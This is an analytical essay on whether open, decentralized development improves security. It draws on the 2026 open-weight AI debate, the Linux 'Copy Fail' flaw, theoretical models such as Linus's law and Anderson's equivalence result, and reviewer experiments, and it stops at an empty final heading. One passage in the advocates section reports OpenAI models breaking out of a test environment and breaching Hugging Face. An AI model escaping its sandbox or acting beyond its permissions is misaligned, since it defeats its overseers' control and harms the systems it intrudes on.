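# Is decentralized development more robust? Evidence from open-source security failures

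## The claim and how to test it

Open-source software is released under a public license that lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* traces the movement to Richard Stallman's GNU Project of 1983 and to Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and it now runs in cloud services, Android phones and supercomputers. Advocates of open AI cite that success to argue that if software built in public by many people turned out to be secure, AI built the same way should be secure too.

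The AI counterpart of open-source software is the open-weight model. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are public for use, inspection and further training, without the full training code or data. Decentralized development is a broader idea, in which no single organization controls who contributes, who decides, who pays or who runs copies. Robustness here means how well a system avoids, finds, fixes and contains security failures.

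### Advocates and opponents

The claim in its current form dates mostly from one week in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count, appeared on 24 July. It argues that open-source software "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test models. It adds that a few closed models amount to a few single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown brings down the whole system.

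Three days later, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a post from the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, strengthened "can be more secure" to "has repeatedly proven more secure". The post offers little to support the stronger wording. Its main statistic, that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial codebases contain open-source components, measures adoption, which low cost could explain just as well as security. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of Red Hat, a company that sells a commercial version of Linux, makes a similar argument. Wright recalls that skeptics once doubted open development could produce reliable systems, and that Linux went on to run most of the world's corporate computing. Wright expects open models, and the open software around them, to prove "the most secure foundation" in turn.

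Also on 27 July, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members build and share open security tools for AI. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, the founders included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Dell and Palantir, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* promises a distributed defense "with no single point of failure". Mani Sundaram, an executive at the network company Akamai, which joined soon afterwards, makes the broadest argument, that the internet is resilient because it is open and distributed, and that AI should be built the same way.

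Among these advocates, the letter's signers and the Linux Foundation accept that nobody can control weights after release, and NVIDIA wants closed models to exist alongside open ones. They also have a recent example from July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face could not get commercial closed models to analyze the attack logs, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and, by NVIDIA's account, worked through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This is good evidence for the value of holding a copy one can run without permission, but not evidence that public scrutiny had made GLM 5.2 itself secure.

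Opponents start from responsibility. A company that controls every copy of a product has customers and courts to answer to. It can use its revenue to pay people whose job is to answer security reports, including the dull ones. When something goes wrong it can patch the product for everybody at once, cut off an abuser or withdraw the product altogether. Open AI projects often have no single body responsible for their security, the R Street Institute notes, and their response to misuse can be slower and less consistent as a result. (The same study warns that closed systems may hide flaws for longer, because fewer people work on them.)

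Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, applied the argument to AI on 27 July. He wrote that guardrails on open weights are very hard to enforce, that developers can barely monitor how people use the weights, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He agrees with the open letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might work quickly, while a defense against a new virus takes years. He does not want a ban on open weights and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Next Web describes Anthropic's own alternative to release as gated access, in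 which vetted organizations get early use of its models to find security flaws and the company keeps the weights.

A separate objection is that visible code helps attackers. In April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source after five years. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault", now that AI can scan a whole codebase for weaknesses. The worry about scanning is well founded, but Cal.com is an awkward test case. It's FOSS pointed out that the company's production code already differed greatly from the public version, so the public code only partly showed attackers what Cal.com was running.

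Axios observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position: NVIDIA gains from every additional model that needs chips, and Anthropic gains when customers cannot get an equivalent model for free. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they sell mostly closed models but signed the letter.

### Five properties

Both camps treat "open" or "decentralized" as one quality. It is at least five, and a project can have any of them without the others:

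- Visible code: outsiders can read what the system consists of.
- Many contributors: many people write and review changes.
- Dispersed authority: no one person or organization decides what goes into a release.
- Dispersed funding: money or paid labor comes from several independent sources.
- No central control of copies: nobody can update, disable or recall the copies in use.

A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. Programmers usually build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. A package that a program needs to work is a dependency of that program, and it usually has dependencies of its own. Developers download packages from a package registry, a central service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Someone who slips harmful code into a popular package can reach every program that depends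 on it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they already trust.

| | Visible code | Many contributors | Dispersed authority | Dispersed funding | No central control of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Yes | Partly: Torvalds has the last word on the main version, but others decide what to ship | Yes: many companies pay developers | Yes |
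| Firefox browser | Yes | Yes, with Mozilla's staff at the center | No: Mozilla decides | No: most income comes from a search deal with Google | Partly: anyone may copy the code, but Mozilla updates most installed browsers |
| One-person npm package | Yes | No | No | No: often there is no funding | Partly: npm can stop new downloads but cannot erase old ones |
| Open-weight model | Partly: the weights, seldom the data or full training code | Few for the original, often many for modified versions | No for the original; anyone may alter a copy | Usually no: one developer pays | Yes |
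| Closed commercial model | No | No | No | No: one company sets the budget | No: the provider can change or withdraw it |

Linux is the only project in the table that comes close to a "yes" in every column, and even it relies partly on donated hosting. Sundaram reports that Akamai agreed in 2025 to run the kernel's distribution infrastructure free of charge. Anyone can also read the code of the one-person npm package, but its security may depend on whether one unpaid person is available. An open-weight model typically comes from a single company and becomes decentralized only after release. Wright's analogy therefore compares open-weight models to Linux, the most decentralized project in the table, though they fully match it only in the last column. The analogy may still hold, but it needs evidence about that column in particular and about what outsiders can learn from weights, which people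 cannot read the way they read source code.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what it should not. A recent one in Linux, which its finders named Copy Fail, has an unusually complete public record.

The Copy Fail vulnerability began in 2017, when a change meant to save work let the Linux kernel's encryption code write its output over the memory that held its input. According to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), that memory could include the page cache, where the kernel keeps working copies of files from disk. An ordinary user could overwrite four bytes at a time in the working copy of a trusted program to become root, the administrator with full control of the machine. The change spread to every mainstream Linux distribution. A distribution is a complete operating system that a company or community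 builds around the kernel, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

The faulty code was then public for roughly nine years. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Xint, suspected that this part of the kernel had received too little attention, and the firm's AI tool then searched the whole encryption subsystem in about an hour. Making the code public did not get the flaw found quickly, but it did allow an outside firm to find it eventually. Nobody can tell from this case how long the same mistake would have survived in a closed kernel.

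Xint reported the flaw privately on 23 March 2026 under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the maintainers time to prepare a fix before publishing details. The kernel's developers responded quickly. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), they acknowledged the report on 24 March, reviewed patches (corrections to the code) on 25 March, and put the fix into the main version of Linux on 1 April.

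The response then slowed. On 22 April the flaw received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and on 25 April a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. On 29 April Xint published a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack. Xint stated on its website that the distributions had used the intervening month to prepare patches and that the major ones were out. The other records contradict this. CERT-EU, which handles security for the European Union's institutions, found on 30 April that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel package, though it listed the new Ubuntu 26.04 as unaffected. James (2026), of the Gentoo distribution, warned the oss-security mailing list that kernel series older than 6.18 still had no fix. Red Hat released its first fix on 4 May, 33 days after the correction to the main version.

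The cause of the delay bears directly on dispersed authority. Each group did what it regarded as its job, but no group was responsible for warning the distributions. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, explained on the same list that the kernel security team's role ends when a fix reaches Torvalds's version: "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone". Kroah-Hartman thought the severity score should have alerted the distributions. But Solar Designer (2026), of the security project Openwall, found that the kernel team had scored 168 vulnerabilities between 7.1 and 9.8 that same Saturday, and nothing in the score made this one stand out.

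Dispersed authority also helped by giving users a second source of fixes, which users of a closed product don't have. AlmaLinux, a free distribution closely modeled on Red Hat's, built its own kernels from the public fix without waiting for Red Hat and had them out on 1 May, as UbuntuPIT reported.

The last step, installation, depends on people the developers never meet. On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu released a stopgap that disabled the faulty component, and fixed kernels followed. Ubuntu's notice *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that most Ubuntu machines apply security updates automatically within 24 hours, but that this one takes effect only after a restart. Attackers moved faster than that, with UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) relaying reports of real attacks on 30 April, one day after disclosure.

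### What to measure

The steps in that history suggest four measures, and attacks of other kinds call for two more.

- Flaws introduced is the number of vulnerabilities that developers put into a given amount of code.
- Time to discovery runs from the moment a flaw enters the code until someone reports it. For Copy Fail it was about nine years.
- Time to fix runs from the report to a correction in the project's main version: nine days. Time to discovery and time to fix together make up the vulnerability lifetime.
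- Time to installation runs from the correction until users' machines are running it. For customers of Red Hat it was at least 33 days.
- Resistance to malicious changes is how hard an attacker finds it to get harmful code into a project or its releases. Copy Fail was an honest mistake and has no bearing on this.
- Spread of damage is how many systems one failure reaches, and how quickly anyone can stop it. Copy Fail reached nearly every distribution at once: their independent owners had all installed the same kernel.

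A project can do well on one measure and badly on another, and each of the five properties plausibly affects some measures more than others. Linus's law, the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that with enough people looking at code every bug is easy for someone, is about discovery and gives no reason to expect fast installation. Control of copies matters most for installation and spread. A central owner can update everyone, but a mistake or break-in at the center can also reach everyone.

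The order of events matters as well as how long they take. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, from the vulnerability coordination center CERT/CC, ranks the ways a case can unfold. The worst include those in which attacks begin before the developer knows of the flaw. In the best, users have installed the fix before anyone publishes an exploit or attacks. Copy Fail fell between the two. The developers knew first and had a fix four weeks before the exploit appeared, but most users could not yet install the fix.

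The list of measures deliberately omits the number of CVEs, although people often use it to compare projects. It counts only flaws that someone found and published, and publishing habits change. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared the entries for January to April 2026 with a forecast of 43,757 for the year and found them running 46 percent ahead. Nearly all of the excess came from two organizations that had begun publishing far more entries. A project with a long list of CVEs may have worse code than its rival, more people searching it for flaws, or a rule that requires it to publish more of them.

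## Theoretical models of many developers

### Linus's law

Eric Raymond stated Linus's law in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of an essay on how volunteers built Linux. He argued that, given enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly identify almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody. His shorter version was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Torvalds objected to an early wording that seemed to imply that the same person finds and fixes the problem. He said that these are often different people and that finding the problem is harder.

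Raymond (2002), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, explained how a crowd might beat a small expert team. Large teams normally lose time to coordination, because 100 people form 4,950 pairs who may need to talk. Open projects avoid most of this lost time because a core of one to three developers coordinates the work, while the hundreds of people around it work on separate problems. The crowd's advantage is greatest with subtle bugs, where nobody knows beforehand which line of investigation will be short. If many people each try a different one, somebody will probably start on a short one.

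If each reader of a program independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of n readers spots it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 100 readers and 95 percent for 300.

That result depends on four assumptions. The first is that people read the code, which publishing it does not guarantee. The blog Open Source Security argued in 2026 that hardly anyone had been looking, since AI tools now find vulnerabilities in almost every project they search. That overstates the case slightly, as some people may have looked and missed them. The second assumption is that readers are competent, because adding readers who have no chance of finding a vulnerability does not help. The third is that they look independently, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested by having programmers write the same program separately. The fourth is that someone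 acts on what the readers find.

Raymond's own evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing, even with so many people changing it. This is weaker evidence for security than for reliability. Users notice a crash and have a reason to report it, whereas a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it. More users means more ordinary use, which may never trigger the flaw.

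### Anderson's equivalence result

Attackers can read public code too. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument comes from the theory of reliability growth, which describes how software improves as testers remove bugs. Suppose a bug has a small probability ε of causing a failure in any one hour of testing. It then escapes t hours of testing with probability e^(−εt). Testers find the easy bugs early and leave a long tail of hard ones. A fuller version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, derives the shape of that tail: in a large program, the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, where K reflects the original quality of the code. To get the failure rate after t hours, multiply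 each rate by the number of bugs that have it and by the share of them that survive, then add up over all rates:

failure rate = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in every further 10,000 hours. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

If the source code is hidden, every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With λ = 5, the testers find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with the source, so they leave a program that somebody with the source could break in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker also lacks the source and works five times more slowly, so the two factors of λ cancel and the attack takes 10,000 hours, the same as for the open program.

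One objection is that a company's own engineers do have the source. Under Anderson's assumptions, if insiders test for a hours and outsiders for b hours, attackers face a failure rate of K/(λa + b) in the closed program and K/(a + b) in the open one. With λ = 5 and insiders doing a tenth of the testing, the closed program's failure rate is 29 percent lower, and an open project would need 40 percent more testing hours to match it. Anderson replied that a big product has dozens of internal testers and perhaps tens of thousands of outside ones, whose contribution soon far exceeds that of the insiders. This was reasonable for Windows in 2002 but is less convincing for a company that can run automated testing on its private source at large scale.

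The proof assumes that a program has enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that developers fix them at once. The Linux flaw Copy Fail breaks the last assumption badly, since attackers could read the fix weeks before most users could install it. Anderson never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics under which all well-designed auctions raise the same revenue. In practice the British and Danish governments raised huge sums from their mobile spectrum auctions and the Dutch and Austrians very little, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that differed. His own list of such conditions is long:

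| Departure from the ideal | How it matters | Side it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Attackers can quickly check public code for a newly published type of flaw; slow patching leaves users of either kind exposed | Either |
| Cost of handling reports | Testers with the source find more bugs early, and the vendor must pay to fix them | Closed |
| Growing complexity | New code brings new bugs, and commercial vendors tend to add features faster | Open |
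| Related bugs | One technique may break many programs, or one defense may block a whole type of attack | Either |
| Code quality | Programmers may take more care when others will read their work, which lowers K | Open |
| Quality of testing | Users of open software may report problems better, but hostile testers find more, and Windows attracts more hostility | Either |
| Vendors' incentives | Firms rush products out, dislike admitting flaws and may leave holes open for governments to use | Open |
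| Many suppliers | Secrecy helps each supplier of a part shift blame to the others | Open |
| Uneven attention | Testers choose what interests them, and dull components may go to the weakest programmers | Either |
| Concentrated attack | An attacker can pick one neglected component while defenders must cover them all | Closed |
| Free riding | People leave reporting and fixing to others; paid staff are easier to direct but may care less | Either |

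Openness can improve code quality even if nobody inspects the code. The Open Source Security blog expresses doubts about Linus's law, but suggests that a lot of open code was good because programmers feared somebody might read it.

Anderson also gives an extreme example in which defenders lose whether the code is open or closed. A program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 0.1 percent. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, trace the underlying dispute to the security researcher Dan Geer. The dispute is over whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each fix makes a program safer, or so dense that one more fix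 hardly matters. They try to settle it with a program designed to generate new vulnerabilities without limit, which provides little evidence of how dense flaws are in ordinary software.

### Who chooses to search

Anderson holds the attackers and defenders fixed and changes only how hard they have to work. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) let them choose where to work, which shifts the result in favor of openness. In their model, some hackers report the flaws they find and others exploit them, and exploiting usually pays better. Anyone can examine an open system for free, while examining a closed one costs k. As more hackers examine the same system, each has a smaller chance of being the first to find a flaw there.

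In the simplest version, a hacker who values a find at V picks the closed system when its extra chance of success, multiplied by V, exceeds k. Suppose k is 2 and a find is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to an honest researcher. The criminal picks the closed system if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, while the researcher needs an increase of about 67 points. Closed systems therefore attract a worse mix of hackers. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, and under a somewhat stronger condition on how many criminals have very high stakes, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

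The proof requires that at least some honest researchers can search open systems at no cost. It also assumes that examining a closed system costs every hacker the same, although the vendor's own engineers already have the source. Their access could reverse the conclusion for a company with a large security team. The model fits best where outsiders do most of the searching.

### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

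How much work will people do if everybody shares the benefit? The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, found that the answer depends on how their efforts combine, and used city walls to illustrate three cases:

- Total effort: the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work.
- Weakest link: the wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point.
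- Best effort, which Varian calls "best shot": the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Finding bugs across a whole program depends mostly on total effort, as in K/t. Reviewing one subtle change is closer to best effort, because one reviewer who understands the change and can block it is enough. Publishing accounts, which let their owners release new versions of a package, are a weakest-link case whenever any one account can publish alone.

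In Varian's model, each person chooses an amount of effort x to maximize vP − cx, where P is the probability that the system works, v is the value of a working system to that person, and c is their cost per unit of effort. In the total-effort case, people stop working when more effort would cost them more than they would gain. The person with the highest ratio of v to c therefore does all the work, and everyone else free rides because that person has already done more than they would have chosen to do themselves. Even the person who works does too little, because they consider only their own benefit. The best-effort case has the same result. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person's effort sets the level for everyone.

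So adding people matters only through the extremes. A larger and more varied group will probably contain somebody keener than anyone in the smaller group, and also somebody more careless. Security improves with size under total effort and deteriorates under weakest link. If the newcomers are identical to the existing members, neither changes. This is quite different from Raymond's picture of a crowd in which everyone does a bit. (Varian gets such extreme free riding partly because he assumes that a person's hundredth hour costs no more than their first. Real volunteers get tired, and several would probably share the work.)

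Varian also adds an attacker. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to work as hard as possible and the attacks continue. An unpaid maintainer whose package protects other people's money is likely to be in the second position.

### The volunteer's dilemma

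Some jobs, such as answering a security report or warning the distributions that a fix is urgent, need only one person. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which any member could do such a job but each would prefer that somebody else did. Everyone gets a benefit b if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts gives up c, which is less than b.

Suppose n people decide independently and at the same time whether to act, and each waits with probability q. Everyone gains b if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses c. In equilibrium nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, so acting and waiting must be equally attractive. Acting always yields b − c. Waiting yields b unless the other n − 1 people also wait, so it yields b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. Setting the two equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

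With c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A single responsible person always acts, because the benefit b exceeds the cost c. Adding potential volunteers raises the chance that no one acts, though never above 20 percent. Lowering the cost is much more effective. At c/b = 0.05, a group of ten fails to act only 3.6 percent of the time. This gives a theoretical reason to pay or support the people who do such work.

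Laboratory evidence supports only one of the model's two predictions about larger groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of different sizes play the game. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but outcomes with no volunteer became rarer, the opposite of the prediction. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by assuming that people choose with some randomness, since in a large group even a little randomness will usually produce a volunteer. *Let George Do It*, another study of the dilemma, points out that many large groups have overcome free riding in practice.

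Open-source projects also differ from the model because people can often see whether somebody has taken on a task. A public bug tracker shows which bugs are still unfixed, so a late volunteer can step in. It is much harder to see that nobody has reviewed a piece of code, because code that ten experts read without finding anything looks the same as code that nobody read. Each possible reviewer can reasonably assume that others have checked it. The dilemma is therefore probably more serious for reviewing code than for fixing bugs.

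### One weak account

A program might have 100 dependencies, each with one publishing account. If attackers have a 1 percent chance per year of taking over any given account, and the takeovers are independent, the chance that at least one account falls in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The same calculation gave 100 readers a 63 percent chance of spotting a flaw, so large numbers help whichever side needs only one success.

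Partial improvements can still help. Fully protecting 90 of the 100 accounts lowers the yearly risk to about 10 percent, and so does cutting every account's risk by 90 percent. Within a single project, the risk depends on the publishing rules as well as the number of accounts. If ten people can each publish alone, the same 1 percent risk per account gives attackers a 9.6 percent chance of getting in during a given year. If two of the ten must approve every release, attackers need two accounts in the same year, and the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

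The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and the record of attacks on registries covers actual account takeovers. The assumption that accounts are compromised independently is also doubtful. If all 100 accounts relied on the same login service, a break-in there could expose them all. Shared dependencies like this make it less likely that at least one account is compromised in a given year, but more likely that many are compromised together.

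### Diversity

Another argument for decentralization is that it can keep systems from all failing at once, even though individual systems will still fail. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made this argument against Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), when Windows accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating-system sales in the United States. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, needed little information about their next target because nearly all machines had the same vulnerabilities. The trade association that published the report had already urged European regulators to act against software monoculture, but the argument does not depend on who published it.

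Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. Redundancy (keeping spare copies of a system) protects against random faults, such as a disk breaking, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw in every copy. An organization needs diversity (systems with different flaws) to protect against such an attack.

The benefit depends on the systems failing independently. If two operating systems each have a 10 percent yearly chance of a disabling attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that both are disabled in the same year is 1 percent. But if both include a component that alone has a 2 percent yearly chance of letting attackers disable them, the chance of losing every system cannot fall below 2 percent, however many more systems with that component the organization adds. In the case of Copy Fail, the shared component was the kernel, which separately owned Linux distributions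 had in common.

Advocates of diversity seldom mention that it can conflict with Linus's law. If a fixed number of testers divide their time equally between two separate programs, each program gets half the testing and, by Anderson's formula, becomes twice as easy to break. Both ideas are used to argue for decentralization, but Linus's law favors concentrating testers on one program, while diversity spreads them across several. A project can avoid this conflict only if diversity brings in new testers or if what testers learn from one program can be applied to the others.

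### What the models predict

Much of the models' apparent disagreement about whether adding people improves security comes from treating all new members alike. Someone who can only read the code and report problems adds to total effort and cannot publish anything harmful, while someone who can also publish releases without anyone else's approval adds another weak link. A project could therefore open its code to everyone and still keep very few publishing accounts.

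Each model also makes a prediction that evidence could contradict:

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linus's law | More independent, competent reviewers shorten the time to discovery | Flaws last as long in closely studied code as in neglected code |
| Anderson | With equal code quality and testing, open and closed programs improve at the same rate | Open and closed versions of the same code, tested equally, drift apart in security |
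| Park and Park | Attackers find flaws before honest researchers more often in closed systems | Attackers are first at least as often in comparable open systems |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Larger groups are more likely to leave an unassigned job undone | Unassigned jobs get done at least as often in large projects |
| Weakest link | Break-ins become more common as more accounts can publish alone | Projects with many such accounts suffer no more break-ins than similar projects with few |
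| Monoculture | The damage from a flaw depends on how many systems share the code, whoever owns them | Separate ownership limits the damage even when the code is the same |

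## Experiments on reviewers and independent teams

The formula behind Linus's law depends on how likely one reader is to spot a given flaw and whether different readers miss different flaws. Neither can be worked out from theory, but a few controlled experiments have measured them.

### What reviewers notice

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment for its conclusion that finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers on the same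 code, which can make manual review impractically expensive.

The number of reviewers needed to find a flaw depends heavily on the flaw. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 people online, of whom 105 had at least three years' professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security beforehand. The change came in two versions, both of which failed to check what users typed in. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which somebody types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The other accepted negative numbers, a flaw that is just as easy to exploit but less well known.

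After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Missing check | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

If reviewers succeed or fail independently, at these rates a project needs three unprompted reviewers for a 95 percent chance of catching the SQL injection. For the same chance of catching the negative number, it needs 13 unprompted reviewers, or eight if they are warned.

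The 2021 experiment had no comparison group that took a second look without a warning, so rereading could explain some of the improvement. The 2022 experiment fixed this by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups. One received no special instructions, one was told to focus on security, and two were told to focus on security and given a checklist. Braz and colleagues found that asking for a security review made participants eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. The checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even when one was tailored to the code. The "eight times" is probably a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference. The 2021 paper similarly reports that participants were "seven times" as likely to find the SQL injection as the negative-number flaw, when 65 percent found the first and 21 percent found the second.

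Reviewers seem not to realize how rarely they think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers which issues they focus on when reviewing code, and only nine mentioned security. Once the survey raised the topic, 111 said they always consider it.

So the number of people reading the code is a poor guide to how many are looking for vulnerabilities. A project might gain more by asking its current reviewers to look for security flaws than by adding a few reviewers without asking them to. This is encouraging for small projects, since asking takes almost no effort, but 45 of the 66 people given the less familiar flaw missed it even after the warning.

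All these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Minnesota instead tested review in a live project by sending Linux developers deliberately flawed patches, and the developers objected that nobody had asked for their consent.

### Programs written separately

The figure of 13 reviewers assumes that reviewers miss things independently, and it is too low if they tend to miss the same things. The best-known test of this kind of assumption, Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, concerns programmers. It examined a technique in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Engineers were already using two-version forms of the technique in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.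 They expected it to improve reliability because they believed that separately written programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

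The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Independence predicts how often failures should coincide. If program i fails on a random input with probability pᵢ, then

chance that none fails: P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

chance that exactly one fails: P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

chance that two or more fail: 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the 27 student programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs in a million, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. That is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

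Individual pairs of programs show the effect more clearly. In one pair, a Virginia program failed 323 times and an Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, although their programmers lived about 3,000 miles apart.

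Some of the causes were ordinary misconceptions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points in a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones.

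Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and several former students attacked the experiment for years. Avizienis wrote that the results measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which six programs showed very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They argued that UCLA's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs were hardly diverse. Their best evidence was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used methods close to UCLA's and had results that also contradicted independence. One of the critics had taken part in it. Knight and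 Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the statistical question.

The implications for diversity are less clear. They concluded only that independence failed for this problem, so reliability estimates that assume it may be too optimistic. Their data show that separate versions still help. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million. Majority votes among three programs failed about 40 times in a million, according to the figures in the reply. If failures had been independent at the same rates, the votes would have failed about once in a million. Writing the program three times therefore removed most failures, but left about 40 times as many as independence would have. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical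 systems need.

Shared failures matter more for security than these averages suggest, because the million inputs were random, whereas an attacker can search for the few that defeat several programs at once. The experiment supports the argument against monoculture, since separately written code was much safer than copies of one program would have been. But it also shows that two products from unrelated teams give less protection than multiplying their failure rates implies.

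AI coding agents also make shared mistakes, even when they come from different vendors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from the 1986 specification. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures in a million tests would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The Shape of Code compares these predictions with the observed numbers, which were 426, 424 and 424.

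### Automated reviewers

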